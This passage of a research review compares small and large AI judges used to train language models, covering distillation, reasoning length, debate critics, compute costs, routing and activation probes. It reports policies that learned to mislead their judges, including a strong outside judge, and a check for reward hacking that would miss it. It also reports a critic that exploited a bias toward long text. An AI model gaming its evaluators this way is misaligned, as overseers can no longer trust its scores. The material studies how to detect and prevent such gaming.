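The table shows how well the main judges matched the reference judge on 738 test examples and what happened to the policies trained against them. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
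| 14B, direct, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, about 982 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better than with 43 tokens, worse than with 982 |
| 8B, reasoning, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

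A judge's agreement with the reference judge on the test poorly predicts the training result in the last column. The 14B direct judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but policies trained against it still ended up reward hacking. The reference judge had written those rubrics, one for each prompt. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge less than either 14B judge did, but policies trained against it kept improving.

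Longer reasoning helped, but the three 8B judges differed in more than the length of their reasoning. Liu and colleagues had the reference judge reason at low, medium and high effort, then trained one 8B judge on each set of reasoning. The judge that wrote the most had therefore also learned from the most thorough examples. The low-effort judge also trained on fewer examples than the other two, about 125,000.

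Distillation made the clearest difference. When the team skipped it and trained the 4B judge by reinforcement learning alone, the judge's agreement fell by less than a point, but reward hacking returned. J1's training resembles this version, since it rewards correct verdicts without supplying a larger model's reasoning. Training policies against Qwen3-4B, with its ordinary reasoning and no training as a judge, also worked poorly. The policies soon received higher scores from Qwen3-4B, but the reference judge found only limited improvement.

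### High scores without better answers

The policies that kept gaining had learned to mislead the reference judge. The team read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge and found that they all used the same strategy. The reference judge's scores had risen slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps and then jumped, probably when the policies learned such strategies. After earlier trials, the team had added a rule against manipulative answers to the judge's prompt. They strengthened the prompt several more times, but the reference judge still gave these outputs high scores.

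The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, another strong judge, which played no part in the training. On Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The Llama policy scored 89.6 percent on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2, but only 39.1 on hard technical prompts. A Llama policy trained on the 8B comparison judge also learned to mislead GPT-4.1, scoring 90.8 on creative writing and 86.2 on the technical prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. The policies built from the two Qwen models didn't do as well on this benchmark, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

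Both kinds of judge therefore led to reward hacking, but the reference judge's scores exposed it only in the policies trained on direct judges. Those policies exploited errors that the reference judge didn't share, so their scores fell. The policies trained on reasoning judges exploited errors that it did share.

This is a problem for a common way of detecting reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers, then checks whether their scores diverge during training. A fixed bias in either judge can't cause this divergence. But in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a stronger judge from another family also scored the policies as improving. A developer relying on this check would probably have kept the worst version of the policy.

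### Reasoning as a way to copy a larger judge

The 4B judge outperformed the 14B one as a trainer, but the distillation results suggest that reasoning alone did not make up for having 10 billion fewer parameters. A small judge that reasoned was no longer a good trainer without the larger judge's reasoning to imitate. Imitation seems to have given the 4B judge a closer copy of the larger judge's standards, including the weaknesses that the policies later exploited.

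Reasoning was still important. The direct judges learned from the same reference judge's scores, but scores alone didn't make them good judges to train a model against. Written reasoning gives a small judge much more information than a single digit, because it shows which features of an answer led to the score. The judge can then learn how to treat answers unlike any in its training data.

The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. One way to separate them would be to distill reasoning from another 4B model that had learned the same scores. If the resulting judge trained policies just as well, the large judge's reasoning wouldn't be essential. Another way would be to distill the large judge's reasoning into a small judge and then make it give verdicts without reasoning first.

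Other research also suggests that a teacher's reasoning has lasting effects. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that judges were less biased if they imitated a teacher's reasoning before reinforcement learning, and that the choice of teacher made a noticeable difference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a judge distilled from a single teacher inherits that teacher's biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and recommends checking it against independent human judgments.

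### A later test that favored direct verdicts

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran the closest later experiment, on creative writing, and got a partly opposite result in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a 32B Qwen3 model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and it was right 79 percent of the time. They then used this reference judge to label pairs of stories for training smaller Qwen3 judges, from 0.6B to 14B. Some of these learned to give a verdict directly, and others learned through reinforcement learning to reason first. Each policy trained against one of these judges wrote two new stories per prompt, and training made it more likely to write the one its judge preferred.

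The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size, but the direct judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings, according to the reference judge. At their best, the policies trained on direct judges led by an average of 126 Elo points. Elo is a rating scale from chess, on which a lead of that size usually means winning about two thirds of the time. In five of the eight settings, the lead was unlikely to be due to chance in the comparisons. The policies trained on reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60.

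Training the judge for longer didn't always help either. One 4B reasoning judge reached 79.2 percent accuracy partway through its training and 82.3 percent at the end, but the earlier version produced a better policy.

Reasoning did little here to make up for a judge's small size. A 4B policy trained against the 8B reasoning judge reached a peak rating of 1,507, barely above the 1,488 it reached with a 4B direct judge and well below the 1,719 it reached with a 14B direct judge. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even among judges that were already larger than the policy.

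The results may differ partly because Raychev and colleagues couldn't distill reasoning from the reference judge, which gave direct verdicts. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, reasoning judges without distillation also worked poorly for training models. Raychev and colleagues did try distilling reasoning from an ordinary 32B Qwen3 model into a 4B judge, but its accuracy reached only 64.7 percent, compared with 83.2 percent after reinforcement learning. The ordinary model hadn't learned to predict the votes, so the 4B judge may have had little to learn from its reasoning.

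The reference judge may explain more. In each experiment, the small judges that worked like the reference judge did best by its standards. Reasoning judges did better when the reference judge reasoned, and direct judges did better when it didn't. Raychev and colleagues suggest that their direct judges and reference judge may share preferences that have little to do with what people like, but they didn't test this.

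A small follow-up didn't settle which kind of policy wrote better stories. A 235B Qwen3 model compared the best stories from each kind and preferred those from policies trained on direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, which could easily be chance. High ratings also didn't guarantee good writing. At its peak, one policy trained on a 4B direct judge began 94 percent of its stories with the same line.

### Protecting a weak judge

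A critic can help a weak judge by pointing out what it has missed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the policy was a model that soon became better at the problems than the judge. In the ordinary setup, the judge read the policy's solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate setup, a second copy of the policy first wrote a critique of the solution. The judge voted eight times. The policy's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

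Without a critic, the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent before falling. Adding a critic slowed the judge's decline considerably and raised the policy's peak accuracy to 74.7 percent. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. An even weaker judge led to faster reward hacking, but letting the policy reply to the critique offset this.

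The critic also needed a word limit. In early trials its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle fault. That could be a serious drawback under a nuanced principle, where a fault may need a longer explanation and no answer key can show whether the critic is right. Small judges were also easily swayed by one-sided arguments in the legal cases that Suttle and Lillis studied.

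Lai and colleagues rewarded a judge only if its verdict was correct and its reasoning matched a reference explanation. Policies trained against the resulting 14B judge averaged 61.7 across eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for those trained against a 14B judge rewarded for verdicts alone. Policies trained against the 8B version averaged 59.7, so better reasons made up for the judge's smaller size in this comparison, though by only 0.3 points.

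The share of verdicts that were both correct and well reasoned also correlated with the policies' quality at 0.92 to 0.96 on three benchmarks, compared with only 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. These figures come from a handful of policies, and several of the judges had been trained specifically for this kind of reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference explanations, so this method too gives a small judge a larger model's reasons.

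Researchers are also trying to catch reward hacking as it happens. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed with known biases planted in the judge, so researchers can check whether an automated detector finds the resulting behavior in the policy's answers.

The most obvious protection is a stronger judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained 7B policies on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b checking the answers against rubrics. A panel of three leading models checked the same answers. On medical questions, the share of rubric items newly credited by GPT-4o-mini that all three panel models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, that share stayed between 15 and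 21 percent. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b agreed with the panel almost as often as gpt-oss-120b did on a fixed test, but the team did not train a policy with it as the judge.

Even training against the stronger judge didn't guarantee better answers. The panel preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it judged overall quality without them. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and less than 9 percent to things it should avoid. A rubric for principle 23 could easily have the same fault. If it gave credit for every viewpoint mentioned, a policy could score well by adding fringe views to every answer.

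### What a machine reference can't show

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge to train and evaluate every small judge and policy by the same standard. Their results show how well a small judge can pass on gpt-oss-120b's preferences, which only roughly match people's. Lai and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b agreed with people on 64.5 percent of the pairs in PPE Preference. In about 41 percent of the cases it got right, its reasons didn't match the reference explanation.

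The judges also had only general instructions about quality, not a constitution. If a developer repeated the experiment with principle 23 and the reference judge misread "all sides" as requiring equal space for each side, the small judge would copy the misreading. The policy would then give moon-landing doubters half of each answer on the subject, and both judges' scores would rise.

Only people can check for that, but they wouldn't need to read everything. After two strong judges had given their policy high scores, Liu and colleagues found out what it was doing by reading about 100 of its outputs. A developer could ask members of the public to compare about 100 answers from several stages of training, without telling them which stage each answer came from.

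## What reasoning costs compared with a larger judge

A developer who finds a small judge's direct verdicts too weak can have it reason first or pay for a larger judge. One way to compare the two is to count arithmetic operations. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. For a judge with N parameters that reads a prompt of P tokens and writes T tokens,

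operations per verdict ≈ 2N(P + T)

For a direct verdict, T is close to zero. A small judge that reasons therefore costs less than a large judge giving direct verdicts as long as

T < P · (N_large/N_small − 1)

With a 1,500-token prompt, a 4B judge can write 10,500 tokens (1,500 × 7) before it uses as much computation as a 32B judge giving a direct verdict. Few judges write that much. Meta's J1 judges typically wrote about 500 tokens. If the 4B judge writes 1,000, its verdict takes 20 trillion operations, about a fifth of the 32B judge's 96 trillion.

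Sampling many chains of reasoning can use up the small judge's compute advantage. Software can process the prompt once and reuse the result, so the compute for k chains is 2N(P + kT). Ten chains of 1,000 tokens still take slightly less compute than the large judge's direct verdict, and eleven take more. With 32 chains, the number DeepSeek-GRM used to get its best scores, the small judge uses about 2.8 times as much compute as the large one.

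The limit is also much lower when the judges are closer in size. For an 8B and a 14B judge, it is only 1,125 tokens. The best 8B reasoning judge that Liu and colleagues trained wrote 982 tokens on average, so with a 1,500-token prompt it would use about 95 percent as much compute as their 14B direct judge.

### What the formula leaves out

Some large models use only part of their parameters for each token, so N in the formula is smaller than their full size. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it is about 3 billion. A 4B judge that uses all its parameters needs more compute than Qwen3-30B-A3B even when it gives direct verdicts, and reasoning adds to the difference. The reference judge that Liu and colleagues used, gpt-oss-120b, also has this design and needs less compute than its size suggests.

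A judge has to keep all its parameters in memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 32B judge needs 64 gigabytes and a 4B judge needs 8, so the smaller judge can run on much cheaper hardware however long it reasons.

Reasoning also takes time. A model can read a whole prompt in parallel but has to write one token after another. *Our Own Jev* (2026) describes a judge that answers three questions about a coding session in one pass, without writing out its reasoning. In one example, a leading model that reasons in prose reaches the same conclusion about 1.77 seconds later. Writing one token at a time uses hardware less efficiently, and commercial providers usually charge more for written tokens than for prompt tokens. If a written token costs four times as much, the limit for the 4B judge falls from 10,500 tokens to 2,625.

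Finally, each new token has to attend to all the earlier ones. Jayarao and colleagues estimate the extra work of writing T tokens, in each layer of the network, as

attention = 2d(PT + T(T − 1)/2)

where d is how many numbers the layer uses to represent a token. The last part grows with the square of T. For a 4B model with typical proportions and a d of 2,560, attention adds about 13 percent to the cost of writing 1,000 tokens and about 44 percent to the cost of writing 10,500. The true limit is therefore somewhat lower than the simple formula suggests.

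### Measured costs

In their tests of Qwen3 judges, Jayarao and colleagues estimated that judging with thinking took 1.3 to 4.3 times as much computing as judging without it, with the highest ratios for mathematics and code. These ratios only compare modes of the same model, because the team's estimates assign the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B judges the same amount of computing for reading a prompt.

A rough comparison between sizes is still possible. Without thinking, the 1.7B and 4B judges appear to have written similar amounts, so the 1.7B judge should need about 1.7/4 as much computing as the 4B judge. The third column below multiplies that fraction by how many times as much computing the judge needs when it thinks.

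| Category | Cost of thinking for the 1.7B judge (without thinking = 1) | Estimated cost compared with the 4B judge without thinking | Accuracy compared with that 4B judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.3 | 0.6 | −2.1 |
| Chat Hard | 1.6 | 0.7 | about equal |
| Safety | 1.3 | 0.6 | −12.5 |
| Mathematics and code | 2.9 | 1.2 | +9.9 |

On Chat Hard, the small judge matches the larger one with about 70 percent of the computing. On mathematics and code, it is more accurate than the larger judge but uses more computing. On Safety, it uses less computing but is far less accurate.

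The rubrics that brought the 1.7B judge level with the 4B judge on Safety increased its computation by only 24 percent. Seven worked examples helped less and required about 7.5 times as much computation as the plain prompt. If the examples stay the same, software can avoid much of that computation by storing the processed text and reusing it for the next pair, because the examples come first in the prompt.

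Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report much higher ratios. On their test sets, reasoning multiplied token use by about 19 for the 1.7B Qwen3 judge and by about 6 for the 4B and 8B judges. The 4B judge's ratio varied by test set, with 3.4 on WildGuardMix (safety prompts) and 11.2 on Magpie Ultra (general instructions).

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang, Zhang and colleagues appear to count only the tokens a judge writes. Suppose a judge reads 1,500 tokens and writes a 150-token explanation. If it writes 6.25 times as much when it reasons, the total rises by only 48 percent, from 1,650 tokens to about 2,440. In both studies the "direct" judge wrote something before its verdict, so the ratios would be higher when compared with a judge whose verdict is read from its first token.

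The small judge's ratio was 19. A small model may write longer reasoning chains than a large one, or write less when it doesn't reason, so a developer using the formula should measure T for the judge in question.

### Labeling once or judging throughout training

The compute used per verdict matters more when a developer needs more verdicts. Bai and colleagues' judge labeled its 182,831 comparisons once, before reinforcement learning began. On a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, the 32B judge would label these in about 49 hours, and the 4B judge, writing 1,000 tokens per verdict, would take about 10 hours. The real difference would be smaller, because writing tokens uses the GPU less efficiently than reading them.

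Saving 39 hours on one GPU is a weak reason to accept worse labels. Lee and colleagues also note that a larger judge may be affordable when it labels the examples only once. The labels can also be reused in several training runs.

A judge has to give many more verdicts when it scores every answer during training. Liu and colleagues trained their policies for up to 1,200 steps, with a batch size of 1,024. A 1,200-step run needs at least 1.2 million verdicts, nearly seven times as many as Bai and colleagues' whole dataset contains, and each new run of that length needs as many again.

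The team used four machines with eight GPUs each to train the policy and another four to host the reasoning judge. A full run took about 120 hours, so the judge's machines used about 3,840 GPU-hours. Reasoning didn't add all of those hours, since a direct judge would need hardware too, but the run shows that even a small judge can take up half the GPUs. The compute required was also why the team trained direct judges up to 14B but reasoning judges only up to 8B.

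A reasoning judge also takes more compute to train. The team measured roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours for a reasoning judge, compared with roughly 80 to 160 for a direct judge. Neither figure includes the compute gpt-oss-120b used to generate the training examples.

Comparing answers in pairs takes even more compute. With eight answers to a prompt, a judge that scores them one at a time gives eight verdicts, while a judge that compares every pair gives 28, or 56 if it judges each pair in both orders. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware.

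### Reasoning only where it pays

Most of reasoning's benefit comes from a minority of pairs, so a judge could reason about those and answer the rest directly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built a router, RACER, that makes this choice for each pair. They ran each judge with and without reasoning on 40,000 pairs with known answers, and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. They then trained the router on these records to maximize accuracy while keeping average token use within a set limit.

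During training, software puts a price λ on computing and raises it whenever the router goes over budget. Apart from some randomness, the router turns reasoning on when

expected gain in accuracy > λ · extra cost

Suppose λ is 0.02 and a verdict without reasoning takes 1 unit. When the judge compares two solutions to an equation, reasoning might raise the chance of a correct verdict by 25 percentage points and take 5 extra units. The gain of 0.25 is more than 0.02 × 5 = 0.10, so the judge reasons. For a question about tone, reasoning might add 1 percentage point and take 3 extra units. The gain of 0.01 is less than 0.02 × 3 = 0.06, so the judge answers directly.

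The team expected real prompts to differ from the training data, so they gave extra weight to the examples the router was handling badly. This should make the router less dependent on the original mix of questions.

On pairs like those in its training data, RACER matched the accuracy of reasoning on every pair at about half the cost. The next table shows averages on unfamiliar benchmarks. Costs are relative to judging without reasoning, which is set to 1, and RACER's budget was 4.

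| Qwen3 judge | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with constant reasoning | Cost of constant reasoning | Accuracy with RACER | Cost with RACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 70.0 | 78.4 | 19.1 | 72.2 | 3.6 |
| 4B | 82.0 | 86.5 | 6.3 | 85.8 | 3.4 |
| 8B | 82.2 | 87.9 | 6.4 | 90.0 | 3.9 |

The RACER results come from a separate experiment, so the comparison is approximate. With routing, the 4B judge kept most of the benefit of reasoning, while the 1.7B judge kept only about a quarter. Reasoning took 19 times as much compute for the 1.7B judge, so it could reason about only about one pair in seven. Routing therefore helped the smallest judge least, although that judge most needed a substitute for size.

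The savings also shrink when the count includes reading the prompt. In the earlier example of a 1,500-token prompt, cutting the compute ratio from 6.25 to 3.4 saves about 18 percent of the judge's operations. The router also uses a separate 4B embedding model to turn the prompt and both answers into numbers. Reading that text takes about as much computing as a direct verdict from a 4B judge, which would more than cancel the saving. A smaller embedding model would need less computing, and routing would still reduce the amount of text the judge has to write.

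Letting the judge decide whether to reason didn't work. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues asked each judge whether it needed to, the answer was yes more than 99 percent of the time.

A developer could instead send the hard cases to a larger judge. By the earlier figures, having the 4B judge decide every pair directly and sending one pair in 12 to the 32B judge takes as much compute as having the 4B judge write 1,000 tokens for every pair. Whether using the larger judge works better depends on how well the small judge's probabilities predict its mistakes.

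RACER's benchmarks include safety questions, but the router is never given a written principle. It also needs thousands of pairs with known verdicts, which nobody has for public principles. Because reasoning helped little with safety, a router trained on these data would probably choose direct verdicts for many of the pairs a constitution is meant to govern.

### Reading a verdict from the activations

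A small judge may give an answer a high score even when its activations indicate that the answer is bad. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such judgments from the activations of models with 0.6B to 8B parameters. They suggest that a model may encode good evaluations even when it writes poor ones.

DeepSeek-V3 rated answers from 1 to 5 on consistency with the problem, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy. The team then gave the small model the same evaluation prompt and recorded the activations in each layer. They averaged these over the tokens, compressed them and trained a simple classifier to predict DeepSeek-V3's rating. Unlike Radharapu and colleagues' probe, this classifier supplies the verdict itself, so the small model generates no text.

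The classifiers were usually trained on fewer than 100 examples per rating. They scored about 80 to 90 percent when separating good answers from bad, but 50 to 60 percent when predicting the exact rating. On most tasks, they scored more than 20 points higher than the same small model did when prompted for a rating. A 1.7B judge that only reads a prompt needs about 5 percent of the computing that a 32B judge does, so even a classifier that only separates good answers from bad could be useful for discarding bad answers before a better judge rates the rest.

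*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) also found that linear probes were more accurate and efficient than written verdicts or token probabilities.

Li and colleagues tested only answers to mathematics and science problems. Fluency, the aspect closest to a matter of taste, was also the easiest, since most answers scored well on it. The classifiers learned from DeepSeek-V3's ratings, so for a principle like number 23 they would learn DeepSeek-V3's idea of balance.

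### Training a judge to answer in one pass

Another option is to use the computing for training, so the judge doesn't have to reason each time. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a test on critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety strategy, where no answer key exists. Human experts had rated the critiques. The judge, Qwen 3.6-27B, read each one and assigned a probability to every digit from 0 to 9. Software then averaged the digits, weighted by those probabilities, to get the judge's rating.

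The test first compared untrained models by how often they ranked critiques in the wrong order, with some mistakes counting more than others. Qwen's weighted error was 0.108 when it gave ratings directly and 0.100 when it reasoned three times and averaged the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of about 0.065 without extended reasoning, so three rounds of reasoning closed only about 20 percent of the gap between Qwen and Opus.

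Training closed more of the gap. The team fine-tuned Qwen on the expert ratings of a few hundred critiques. The target for each critique was a bell-shaped set of probabilities centered on the expert's rating, so training penalized a near miss less than a large error and the judge could still express doubt. The trained one-pass judge closed about half of the gap between the untrained Qwen and Opus with reasoning. In one of the five data splits, training for four times as long lowered the error from 0.076 to 0.053.

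Most of the improvement came from spotting bad critiques. In one test set, the untrained model gave top marks to 29 percent of the worst model-written critiques, and the trained model gave top marks to none of them. The improvement remained when the team had the critiques reworded, so the judge hadn't just memorized phrases, though it may still rely on cues that rewording preserves.

Much smaller judges can work if each has a narrow job. In *TinyJudge*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a group of models with about 0.6B parameters to check instructions that software can't verify, such as a request for a certain tone. Each learned from larger models' judgments. Their rewards were 12 percent more precise than the baselines', and total training was three times as fast. By comparison, a general Qwen3 judge of that size did no better than chance on safety. However, tone is a narrower thing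 to judge than balance, and a constitution with 75 principles might need dozens of these specialists.

*DecomposeRL* (2026) applies the same idea to checking factual claims. A 32B judge had dominated GPU use during training, so the team replaced it with eight small classifiers trained on its earlier verdicts. Training the classifiers took about 24 GPU-hours and had to be done only once.

Of these methods that use less compute, the judge of conceptual arguments comes closest to a test on value-laden questions, because people supplied the ratings and no calculation could settle them. But critiquing an argument well differs from reading a public principle fairly, and nobody has yet trained a policy against that judge. Its developers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, every policy trained against a one-pass judge ended in reward hacking, so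 a policy may still learn to exploit a judge that takes little compute to run.
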